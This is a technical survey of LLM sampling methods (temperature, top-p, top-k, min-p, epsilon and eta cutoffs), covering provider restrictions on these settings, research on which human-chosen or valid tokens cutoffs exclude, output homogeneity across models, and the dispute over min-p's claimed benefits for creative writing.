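Many developers still treat a low temperature as a safeguard. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a hospital bedside system that sets the temperature to 0.2 as one of several defences against hallucination. The stated reason is that consistency matters more than varied wording in that setting. This is sensible, even if the low temperature does little to make the text true. The system also rejects any text containing a number it can't trace to the prompt, which can catch confident errors that a low temperature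 can't.

Users of the leading commercial models have less and less control over these settings. The table summarises the rules for some models from 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Can users set temperature and top-p? |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | One of the two, but not both |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No, only the default values |
| Gemini 3 | Yes, but Google advises leaving temperature at 1.0 |
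| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | No, the models ignore them |
| GPT-5 nano | Only a temperature of 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes, if reasoning is off |
| Open models that users run themselves | Yes |

Anthropic first restricted sampling settings with Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Its *Release Notes* (2025) state that users can set temperature or top-p for that model, but not both. *Request and Response*, in Amazon's AWS documentation, gives the same rule for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

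Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026 (Kim, *Claude Opus 4.7*), no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, ignores these settings if a user sends them (OpenRouter, 2026). Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for Sonnet 5. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, another such service, any temperature or top-p other than the default produces an error with Claude Fable 5.1. Users also can't switch off that model's reasoning (Anthropic, *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*).

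Google has moved in the same direction. The developer Vincent Schmalbach reported in July 2026 that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore temperature, top-p and top-k. Later generations are due to return an error, but until then a developer may not notice that setting temperature to 0 does nothing. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets temperature to 0 and top-p to 0.95 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google replaced that model with 3.6 Flash on 8 October 2026 (Google, 2026), so both settings stopped working for anyone who copied the code and changed only the model's name.

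Much of the available detail on OpenAI's models comes from users. According to an error message quoted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on the company's forum, GPT-5 nano supports only the default temperature of 1. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix* (2026), users compiled a table of what each model accepts. Reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 allows temperature and top-p when its reasoning is off. A forum post from August 2026, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, mentions that more models now work this way. The reseller EvoLink lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models whose reasoning cannot be switched off, so users probably can't adjust the temperature of either.

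A provider may still apply its own cutoff, but outsiders can't turn it off to measure its effect. Outsiders who want to test confident decoding or add it as a defence are therefore increasingly limited to open models.

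## Valid and human-chosen words that a cutoff excludes

At everyday settings, a cutoff prevents few errors in recent models, so its value as a defence depends partly on what else it removes. Some researchers measure this by counting the words in human writing that a cutoff would have excluded. Others label a model's candidate tokens as valid or invalid and check how well a cutoff separates them.

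### The exclusion rate

Garcés Arias and colleagues ran 5,261 human-written texts (fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports) through five open base models with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters. At each position, the model computes its probabilities from the human text so far, and the cutoff selects the set of tokens $S_t$ that it would keep. The exclusion rate is the share of positions at which the person's actual next token $x_t$ falls outside that set:

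$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[x_t \notin S_t\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the token is missing and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Rule | Human tokens excluded | Tokens kept, on average | Probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=10$ | 18.8% | 10 | 82% |
| Top-k, $k=50$ | 8.1% | 50 | 92% |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 8.8% | 86 | 92% |
| Top-p, $p=0.95$ | 4.7% | 211 | 96% |
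| Epsilon, 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 | 96% |
| Epsilon, 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 | 94% |
| Eta, 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 | 95% |
| Locally typical, $\tau=0.9$ | 8.8% | 91 | 92% |
| Locally typical, $\tau=0.2$ | 54.9% | 8 | 46% |

In a separate run on the same texts, top-k at 10 would exclude 18.1% of human tokens and top-p at 0.9 would exclude 8.0%. Greedy decoding would exclude 49.5%, because it allows only the model's top token. The typical human token ranks first or second, but between 4% and 7% of human tokens rank below 100th.

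In every row, the share of human tokens excluded is close to the share of probability the rule removes. Top-p at 0.9 excludes 8.8% of human tokens and removes 8% of the probability on average. It removes less than 10% because the last token it keeps usually takes the total past 90%. If people chose tokens exactly as often as the model predicts, any cutoff that removed 8% of the probability would exclude 8% of the tokens they chose. The exclusion rate therefore depends largely on the cutoff setting.

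The match is also some evidence against the theory of the unreliable tail. If the tail were mostly noise left over from training, human-chosen words should turn up there much less often than the model predicts, and in these texts they don't. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that this aggregate agreement doesn't show that the models are calibrated. A model could assign the tail the right total probability but give too much of it to nonsense and too little to good words.

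The fiction and Wikipedia texts were probably in the models' training data, which would make their words look more predictable than those in new writing. With top-k at 10, a news passage about events in January 2026, after all the models were trained, had exclusion rates of 24.6% for GPT2-XL and 14.8% for Qwen2-7B. These rates are near the average for the older news reports, but they come from only one passage.

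### Why probability floors exclude fewer human words

Epsilon-sampling and eta-sampling, which set a minimum probability for each token, exclude fewer human-chosen tokens than top-p does. Epsilon-sampling at 0.0003 excludes 4.2% of them and top-p at 0.9 excludes 8.8%, when the two keep about the same number of candidate tokens. In each of the five models, both methods had a setting that excluded 23% to 38% fewer human-chosen tokens than top-p at 0.9 while keeping fewer candidate tokens on average.

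A small invented example shows where the advantage of a probability floor over top-p comes from. At one step, a single word has probability 0.91 and nine others have 0.01 each. At another, 100 words have 0.0085 each and 1,500 have 0.0001 each. Top-p at 0.9 keeps one word at the first step, losing 9% of the probability, and 600 at the second, losing 10%. A floor of 0.0003 keeps all ten words at the first step, losing nothing, and 100 at the second, losing 15%. On average, the floor keeps 55 words and loses 7.5% of the probability, while top-p keeps about 300 words and loses 9.5%.

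More generally, among rules that keep the same average number of tokens per step, a single probability floor for all steps keeps the most probability. If a rule keeps a token at one step and drops a more probable one at another, swapping the two raises the total probability kept without changing the number of tokens. When people's choices follow the model's probabilities, the single floor also excludes the fewest of their words.

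Garcés Arias and colleagues explain the result differently, noting that a floor allows more words where the distribution is flat. Unlike top-k, top-p does this too, so much of the floor's gain over top-p probably comes from steps where the model is confident and the floor keeps alternatives such as "was" after "My name".

Locally typical sampling also excludes words that people choose, because it too keeps only a fixed share of the probability. At 90%, it usually keeps nearly the same words as top-p. At $\tau=0.2$, it drops many of the most predictable words as well as the rare ones, and so excludes more than half of the tokens in human text.

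Floor rules do not necessarily produce better text. Garcés Arias and colleagues had two models continue all the openings and trained simple classifiers to tell the results from human writing by their predictability and variety of wording, but nobody rated the quality of the text. With Qwen2-7B, epsilon-sampling at 0.0003 lowered the classifiers' AUROC by 0.14 compared with top-p, so the text resembled human writing more closely. With GPT2-XL the results were mixed, and some settings that excluded fewer human-chosen words made the text easier to detect.

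### Whether an excluded word is a loss

A cutoff mostly excludes content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, names and numerals). In a separate analysis of 600 passages with three smaller GPT-2 models, top-k with $k=10$ excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words and 12.0% of those in function words such as "the" and "of". With $k=50$ the figures were 24.4% and 2.7%. Adverbs, verbs and adjectives were excluded most often, at 52% to 55% with $k=10$. Fewer content words were excluded with the larger GPT-2 models, but the ratio between content and function words hardly changed. Nobody has repeated the analysis on a current model.

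Excluding a valid word need not harm a single text if the remaining words work as well. Suppose a person wrote "She walked into the conservatory" and the cutoff leaves only "kitchen", "room" and "garden". Any of these makes a good sentence, but a reader of a thousand stories might notice that nobody in them ever enters a conservatory. The cutoff reduces variety between texts, which matters more to a writer who wants an unusual setting than to one who wants any plausible setting.

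Numerals and names differ from other words because a correct one often has no substitute. In the GPT-2 analysis, top-k at 10 excluded 47.7% of tokens in numerals and 35.4% of those in names. Human texts contain many true dates and surnames, so a cutoff meant to prevent fabrication also stops the model from writing some true details.

However, removing a word that the model would rarely have written does little immediate damage. If the right year has a probability of 0.005 and ranks 30th, plain sampling produces it once in 200 tries, so a cutoff that removes it lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. The cutoff would do more harm if a later step, such as a check against a database, could have picked the right year out of many attempts.

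The exclusion rate is also a limited measure of what a cutoff loses, because it counts the human-chosen words that the cutoff discards but not the bad tokens. The words it counts include people's misspellings and clumsy choices. A rule that kept the whole vocabulary would have an exclusion rate of zero, but it would also let in all the nonsense. Judging a cutoff requires some measure of both the human-chosen words and the bad tokens it discards.

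### Weighing variety against risk

Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, built such a measure from the English Wikipedia. They left out sentences containing proper names or other words absent from a list of about 355,000, and arranged the rest in a tree, where sentences with the same opening share a path until the word where they differ. At each branch, the tree lists every word that follows that opening in those sentences.

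For each opening, they found the number of top-ranked tokens $A^*$ that a model must keep to include every word on the list. A rule that keeps $A$ tokens then gets two scores:

$$\text{recall} = \min\left(\frac{A}{A^*},\,1\right), \qquad \text{risk} = \max\left(\frac{A}{A^*}-1,\,0\right)$$

Suppose the lowest-ranked of the observed words is the model's 200th choice. A rule that keeps 50 tokens has a recall of 0.25 and no risk. A rule that keeps 300 has a recall of 1 and a risk of 0.5, because it keeps 100 more tokens than the 200 needed to include every observed word.

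How well a rule performs depends on its settings, which makes comparisons between rules unreliable. Zhou and colleagues therefore set every rule to the same average risk over 593 openings and compared recall. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. Adaptive sampling chooses a cutoff that keeps the entropy close to that of the full distribution, and Mirostat varies the cutoff to keep the text about equally surprising throughout.

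| Rule | Recall at average risk 1 | At risk 5 | At risk 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sampling | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Mirostat | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Top-k | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Eta-sampling | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Top-p | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Top-p was designed as an improvement on top-k but did worse in most comparisons, although it overtook top-k in the Llama 2 and Mixtral models when the settings were loose. The comparison with human writing partly agrees, since top-k at 50 excluded slightly fewer human tokens than top-p at 0.9 while keeping a smaller set on average. Top-p probably does worse because it admits enormous numbers of words at the few steps where the probability distribution is flat, which raises its average risk without adding much at other steps. Zhou and colleagues did not test min-p or locally typical sampling.

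The recall figures look much worse than the exclusion rates. At a risk of 15, top-p had a threshold of about 0.86 and kept on average a third of the tokens needed, while the exclusion rate at such a threshold is somewhere between 8% and 16%. Both can be true because a few common words account for most of what people write after a given opening. Most of the possible words are rare, so a cutoff can remove a large share of them while excluding only a small share of word use.

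The measure counts a good word as a risk if it ranks low and never appears after the opening in Wikipedia. It also ignores any bad token that ranks above the lowest observed word, because Zhou and colleagues reason that no cutoff could remove that token without also removing good words. They assume that such cases are less serious than a badly placed cutoff, since most bad tokens are in the tail.

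They also tested GPT-2 XL on the misconception questions of TruthfulQA. Greedy decoding answered 33.8% correctly and plain sampling 42.1%. Top-p scored between 35.5% and 38.9%, improving as the threshold loosened, and top-k with a medium setting did best, at 43.6%. One would expect this pattern when a model's most probable answer is a popular mistake, though GPT-2 XL is a weak model and the questions are unusual.

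### Valid tokens far down the ranking

Bad tokens that outrank good ones turn out to be common. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, call a token valid if at least one acceptable response can follow from it, and define two properties that a model's probabilities should have. A model has order calibration if every valid token $v$ is at least as probable as every invalid token $w$:

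$$p(v) \ge p(w)$$

It has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number $N(v)$ of valid responses that begin with it:

$$p(v) \propto N(v)$$

Neither order calibration nor shape calibration is calibration in the usual sense, which concerns how often a model is right. Suppose someone asks a model for a random Australian state. There are six, and each begins with a different word, so a shape-calibrated model would give each first word a probability of one sixth. A model that gives Victoria 0.7 and the other five 0.05 each, with the rest on wrong answers of at most 0.01 each, has order calibration but not shape calibration. If "Canberra", which is not a state, becomes more probable than "Tasmania", order calibration fails too, and any cutoff that keeps Tasmania also keeps Canberra.

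Nobody can list all the valid responses for a story, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues approximated them. They forced the model to write a candidate token, let it finish the story by greedy decoding, and had a second model grade the result from 1 to 10 for grammar, sense and overall quality. They counted the token as valid if the story scored at least 9 on all three. The table shows some candidates for the token after "In" at the start of a very short story by Qwen3.5-35B.

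| Rank | Beginning of the story | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In 2045 | 10 |
| 43 | Inedible | 8 |
| 201 | In Obsidian City | 10 |
| 208 | Ineeded | 7 |
| 507 | Inebriated | 10 |
| 10,002 | In Eco-Station | 10 |
| 23,606 | In gone | 7 |
| 35,007 | In Darth Vader's castle | 10 |

Any cutoff that kept "Obsidian" and "Inebriated" would also keep "Ineeded". In a story task, the researchers moved the cutoff down the ranking to keep more tokens. Precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, fell sharply near the top, while recall, the share of valid continuations still reachable, was still rising slowly tens of thousands of ranks down. When they followed branches for up to three tokens, the best compromise between precision and recall worsened with each step. Larger models in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families did only slightly better.

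These labels are approximate. On 100 texts, the grading model agreed with human labels 80.9% of the time. It agreed with another model, GPT-5.4, only 73.4% of the time. Grading a completed text also counts later errors against the first token, although the results barely changed when the researchers sampled ten completions per token instead of using greedy decoding. Most importantly, the experiment measures whether rare tokens lead to acceptable writing, which can include a story opening about Darth Vader's castle. The share of rare tokens that lead to true statements could be much lower.

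### How the losses multiply

Small losses at each step can compound over a text. If a cutoff drops 20% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the valid ten-step sequences remain reachable.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a theorem that also covers cutoffs which are strict at some steps and loose at others. They consider a decoder that draws uniformly from the tokens it keeps, and they measure local losses as $-\ln(\text{precision})$ and $-\ln(\text{recall})$. A step is hard if every cutoff with a precision loss of at most $\eta$ has a recall loss of at least $\rho$. Suppose $m$ steps are hard and at least a share $1-\delta$ of the finished texts must be valid. Then

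$$\text{recall} \;\le\; \exp\left[-\rho\left(m-\frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)\right]$$

whenever the inner bracket is positive. The fraction is the number of steps at which the cutoff can afford to be loose. With a 20% loss at each hard step, $\rho$ is 0.22. If $\eta$ is 0.1, a step is loose when more than about 9.5% of the tokens it keeps are invalid. For 90% of texts to be valid, the cutoff can be loose at roughly one of ten hard steps, and at most 14% of the valid texts remain reachable.

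The theorem applies to any cutoff that keeps the top-ranked tokens and drops the rest, even one that adapts to each step. Its conclusion depends on how many steps are hard, and the experiments could check this only over three consecutive tokens. Real decoders also don't draw uniformly from the tokens they keep, so an invalid token near the cutoff does less harm than in the theorem.

An 89% loss can also sound worse than it is. If each of the ten steps has 100 valid options, there are $10^{20}$ valid texts, and the remaining 11% is far more than anyone could read. The loss matters only if the unreachable texts differ from the rest in some interesting way.

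### What an ideal filter would recover

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared ordinary cutoffs with an oracle, a filter that uses the validity labels to choose tokens. They used the oracle for only the first two tokens of each response, then let the model continue normally. For the ordinary methods, they tried many temperatures and cutoff settings and took the most diverse result among those with a validity of at least 0.8. They measured diversity of meaning by the average distance between embeddings, and they measured overlap in wording with Self-BLEU.

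| Method | Diversity of meaning | Overlap of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No cutoff | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Choosing two tokens by validity instead of rank raised the diversity of meaning by about a fifth over the best ordinary method, so valid tokens that a cutoff discards do lead to different stories, at least near the start. But the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15. The oracle also drew uniformly from its valid tokens, according to the procedure's description, so part of its advantage may come from a flatter distribution rather than a better ranking.

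In the bottom row, top-k and min-p gave more diverse text than no cutoff at the same minimum validity. Without a cutoff, the temperature has to stay low enough to keep the whole tail improbable. A cutoff reduces variety at a fixed temperature, but it also lets the operator raise the temperature, which spreads the probability more evenly over the remaining tokens and can increase variety.

### When the ranking is right but the probabilities are not

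Temperature alone is a poor way to get variety even if all the valid tokens rank first. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for an idealised model under these conditions:

- At every step, each token is less probable than the one ranked above it by a constant factor $q$.
- The valid tokens are exactly the top $v$ tokens, and $v$ depends only on the position in the text.
- All valid texts have the same length and are equally desirable.
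- The decoder uses temperature but no cutoff.

They define diversity as $e^{H}/|V|$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over valid texts and $|V|$ is the number of valid texts. It equals 1 if all valid texts are equally likely. If at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the output is valid, and $m$ steps have more than one valid token, then

$$\text{diversity} \;\le\; e^{-m\,c(\varepsilon)},$$

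where $c(\varepsilon)$ is positive and approaches $\ln 2$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. With very strict validity, each such step at least halves the diversity.

In the proof, the chance of drawing an invalid token at a step is $q^v$. Making this chance small requires a small $q$, which also makes the lower-ranked valid tokens improbable. For example, if a text has ten steps with ten valid tokens each, and 90% of texts must be valid, each step may produce an invalid token only about 1% of the time, assuming equal risk at every step. This makes $q$ about 0.63. The entropy at each step then equals that of 5.7 equally likely tokens instead of ten. Over ten steps, diversity is $0.567^{10}$, or about 0.3%.

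A cutoff of the right size can solve this problem. In the idealised model, keeping exactly the top ten tokens and raising the temperature without limit would make all valid texts equally likely. But the ordinary rules can only estimate the right size from the probabilities.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this on tasks where they knew every valid answer, such as naming a random US state or writing a list of random digits, and could compute each answer's probability exactly, without a grading model. One cutoff used the number of valid tokens at each step but not their identity. With this cutoff, Llama-3.1-8B reached perfect validity and diversity on the US states, so the valid tokens all ranked above the invalid ones. Top-k, top-p and min-p fell short at every combination of temperature and setting because they put the cutoff in the wrong place.

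Limiting the sum of the random digits made the task harder, because the valid choices at each step depended on the earlier ones. Even a cutoff of the right size then fell short of the ideal result, so the models must have ranked some invalid digits above valid ones. A badly sized cutoff seems to be the main problem for a simple list of options, and bad ranking seems to add to it when constraints interact.

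### How alike responses are at ordinary settings

The probabilities in these tests were very uneven before any cutoff. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct made some lists of three random digits orders of magnitude more probable than others, although all were equally valid. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 repeatedly for a random city and nearly always got one of the same few, usually Valparaíso in Chile.

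In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in ordinary use. They chose 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which the main paper covers. They sampled with top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1. They compared the responses by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and was between 0.1 and 0.2 for responses to different requests.

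One model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Changing the decoder did little to reduce the similarity. With min-p at 0.1 and a temperature of 2, 61.2% of pairs were still above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that responses to different requests are the wrong comparison, because two answers to the same request share a subject, length and tone even when their ideas differ. They reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that expressed different ideas, using both automatic clustering and labels from a language model. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32%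 of them had a similarity above 0.8.

Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the share of pairs above 0.8 in the original min-p test was still two to three times as high. Schaeffer and colleagues also reproduced the high average with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, finding an average similarity of 0.805 between responses from the same model.

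Their count of metaphors is clearer than either average. The 15 models used a river in 80.5% of 750 responses when asked for a metaphor about time. In the original study's data, which came from asking for a metaphor "involving time", the figure was 90.2%. The rest used many other images, including a thief, a weaver and a glacier. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so other subjects would probably give less extreme results.

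It is also unclear how varied human answers would be. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and human writers might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Both studies used top-p at 0.9 for most models, so neither separates the model's effect from the cutoff's. The oracle experiment suggests that this cutoff wasn't the main cause, since top-p and plain sampling had the same diversity at their best settings. The prompt seems to matter more. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many independent directions one model's embeddings cover rose from 17.4 to 28.9. Among responses that fitted a single idea, the share expressing the most common one fell from 48% to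 about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers did not check whether the new metaphors were good.

### Post-training as a cause of sameness

Several studies trace part of the sameness in models' output to post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes up to three stages of post-training in the Olmo 3 family. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses, preference training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning on rewards for its own attempts. Each stage can narrow the model's output because it makes a preferred kind of answer more probable and others less so. Six versions in the family went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so that stage can be studied by itself.

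*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) compares earlier findings and shows that they depend on what researchers count. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-trained models covered fewer of the valid answers on tasks that have many. Murthy and colleagues gave models different personas and found that training on human or AI feedback made the personas' associations more alike than instruction tuning alone did.

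Shypula and colleagues found a partly opposite result for computer code. Models trained on preferences wrote programs with less varied wording and structure, but produced more programs that both worked and did different things, mainly because more of their programs worked. In a hypothetical case, a base model might write ten programs that all behave differently, of which two work, while a post-trained model might write ten with only five different behaviours, of which four work. The post-trained model's set is less varied but more useful. When most of a base model's outputs are already acceptable, as with metaphors or names of cities, post-training can't increase the share of valid outputs as much, and the loss of variety is easier to see.

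A cutoff can exclude more good words after post-training has concentrated probability on one of them. Suppose a base model choosing a metaphor for time gives "river" a probability of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 evenly over 60 good images. Top-p at 0.9 keeps "river" and 50 of the others. If post-training raises "river" to 0.9 and leaves the 60 images to share 0.1, the same cutoff keeps only "river". Without the cutoff, about five in 50 responses would use another metaphor, and with it none would. In this example, post-training causes most of the sameness, and the cutoff removes the remaining variety.

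## How people and automated judges rate creative output

Discarding usable words matters to a reader only if those words would have made the writing better or more original. Researchers test this by raising the temperature or loosening the cutoff, so that the model picks improbable words more often, and having people or other models rate the results.

### Stories at seven temperatures

Many users think of temperature as a language model's creativity setting. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* by giving Llama 2-Chat 70B a single prompt, "Write a story.", at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. They kept top-k at 50 throughout because they expected the text to deteriorate without it, so the experiment measures the effect of temperature only when the model is limited to the 50 most probable tokens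 at each step.

One study treated the story produced by greedy decoding as the model's standard answer and used embeddings to compare it with 100 stories generated at each temperature. High-temperature stories were not much further from the standard one than low-temperature stories were. Raising the temperature mainly made it quicker to find an unusual story that the model could also have written at a lower temperature.

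Thirty-six people, most of them with little experience of writing or reviewing stories, each rated five stories from a set of 31 on four scales from 1 to 5. They scored novelty and typicality by comparison with the greedy story. They also scored cohesion, which is how well the sentences and events connect, and how hard the story was to follow.

| Rating | Change per unit of temperature | Standard error |
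|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.31 | 0.14 |
| Typicality | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| Cohesion | −0.18 | 0.11 |
| Difficulty of following the story | +0.24 | 0.12 |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased novelty ratings by about 0.6 points and difficulty ratings by about 0.5. Both effects are small, since the ratings on each scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2. Of the four ratings tested, only these two showed statistically significant effects, and neither would remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

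The novelty score also measures how much a story differs from one particular story, which is closer to diversity than to originality. Some participants counted a switch to fantasy as novel, although fantasy is common in fiction. The study is fair evidence that raising the temperature adds a little variety and somewhat reduces clarity, but it is weak evidence about creativity.

### The claims for min-p

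If high temperatures mainly harm coherence, a better cutoff might remove the nonsense without losing novelty. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that the min-p cutoff improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Reviewers for ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, ranked their paper among the 20 best submissions.

GPT-4 Turbo served as an automated judge of creative writing by a small open model, OpenChat 3.5. It compared the model's output under roughly 40 settings with the output from plain sampling at temperature 1. The table shows a selection of these settings.

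| Setting | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 46.6% |
| Top-p 0.9, temperature 1 | 50.1% |
| Top-p 0.98, temperature 1 | 50.4% |
| Min-p 0.1, temperature 1 | 50.1% |
| Min-p 0.05, temperature 1 | 52.0% |
| Min-p 0.1, temperature 1.5 | 56.5% |
| The same, with another random seed | 52.9% |
| Top-p 0.9, temperature 1.5 | 2.1% |

The 95% margin of error is 3.7 points in every row except the last, where it is 1.5, so at temperature 1 the judge could not distinguish the cutoffs from plain sampling. Greedy decoding was not clearly worse either, but a judge reading only one greedy story can't tell that the model would write the same story every time.

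At temperature 1.5, min-p did far better than top-p, whose output collapsed. Min-p's advantage at 1.5 over plain sampling at 1 is less certain, because the difference was within the margin of error in a run with another seed. A separate test by the developer Ilya Gusev provides stronger evidence for min-p. On EQ-Bench, another automatically judged writing benchmark, min-p at temperature 1.5 scored 62 and the baseline at temperature 1 scored 51.5.

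Nguyen and colleagues also ran a human study, in which Llama 3 70B responded to "Write me a creative story?" under plain sampling, top-p and min-p, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Top-p and min-p each had a loose and a strict setting. The researchers recruited 70 regular users of language models and excluded 16 who failed attention checks. The other 54 read three short samples from each combination and scored each set from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. The table gives the average quality score followed by the average diversity score.

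| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 | Top-p 0.1 | Min-p 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 8.02 / 7.74 | 5.96 / 2.40 | 7.06 / 5.83 |
| 2 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.98 / 7.96 | 5.43 / 1.83 | 7.62 / 6.91 |
| 3 | 6.83 / 7.43 | 7.11 / 7.49 | 7.57 / 7.66 | 5.75 / 2.25 | 7.74 / 7.60 |

From these scores they concluded that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings".

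The clearest result in the table is for top-p at 0.1, a form of confident decoding that is nearly greedy. Readers gave it about 2 out of 10 for diversity and rated its quality about two points lower than that of the looser cutoffs. They may have marked quality down because they had to read almost the same story three times, or the particular stories may have been weaker. Either way, readers notice the loss of variety when a cutoff is this strict and they see several outputs together.

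### The reanalysis

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the published data and found several problems. The original paper reported the scores for top-p and min-p but omitted those for plain sampling, a third of all the scores collected, without saying so.

They then directly tested the claim that min-p is consistently better. They used the loose settings because min-p is promoted as combining high quality with high diversity, and because min-p's developers had called the strict settings "quite experimental". Two ratings, three temperatures and two rival methods gave 12 comparisons. Min-p was significantly better in five at the usual 5% level. Some of 12 tests can pass by chance, so the standard Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, in each. Only the comparison with plain sampling on quality at temperature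 3 met that threshold.

The original analysis gave a different result because it pooled every setting into a single test. Those settings included top-p at 0.1, which scored very low and reduced top-p's average. A significant difference between the pooled averages therefore doesn't show that min-p was better in each setting. Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the preferences in participants' written comments, and more people said they preferred plain sampling to min-p than the reverse.

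These tests do not prove that the samplers are equal. Min-p had the highest average in all six rows of scores for the loose settings, so it may have a small advantage that the study was too weak to confirm. A more serious problem is that all 54 participants read the same three samples from each setting. Their scores measure those samples fairly precisely, but a sampler that happened to produce one good story would look better than it is, however many people rated it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity score for each setting is an estimate from a single set of three samples.

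The automated comparison had a different weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it tried min-p at about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling. Trying more settings tends to raise the best score by chance. Suppose every setting truly wins 50% of comparisons and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, as the margins above imply. The best of two settings would score 51.1% on average, the best of ten 52.9%, and the best of twenty 53.5%. Chance could therefore explain several points of min-p's lead, but probably not a score as high as 56.5%.

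Schaeffer and colleagues ran nine models, each in a base and an instruction-following version, on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. They tried 31 temperatures and up to six cutoff settings per sampler. To compare the samplers fairly, they repeatedly drew the same number of settings at random for each and compared the best scores. Min-p matched the others or did slightly worse. In a blog post of the same title, Schaeffer (2025) adds that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 model versions, and that top-p was better for the other three. When the researchers corrected the format of the prompts, min-p scored highest on two versions.

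The equal-tuning result is strong evidence about mathematics, where every answer is right or wrong, but we can conclude little from it about stories. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with human ratings of creative writing, which would be expensive.

### A second human study

The min-p paper was substantially revised in response. The new version adds the missing scores and withdraws a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, which came from a search with many false matches. It also reports a second human study. Schaeffer objects that the changes came after peer review had ended, so the reviewers never assessed the new material.

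Nguyen and colleagues had also found that participants in their first study overlooked incoherence. Participants gave 7 or 8 out of 10 to one passage from plain sampling at temperature 3 containing the phrase "water cascader down massive cavern". For the new study, they told participants to read closely and penalise incoherence. They also used one complete story from each setting and applied temperature before the cutoff instead of after it. The scores are again listed with quality first, then diversity.

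| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 / 6.70 | 6.67 / 6.23 | 7.57 / 6.97 | 7.20 / 6.53 | 7.33 / 6.63 |
| 2 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 7.37 / 6.97 | 7.50 / 7.10 | 1.37 / 1.37 | 6.03 / 7.80 |
| 3 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.23 / 1.27 | 5.80 / 5.90 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.27 / 1.30 |

Min-p clearly protects stories at temperatures that ruin them under the other samplers. "Turning Up the Heat", the paper that introduced min-p, presents this as confirmation of its claim, but concedes that min-p's scores at these temperatures can be lower than those available at ordinary temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues consider that concession decisive, because a writer who wants the best story can use temperature 1.

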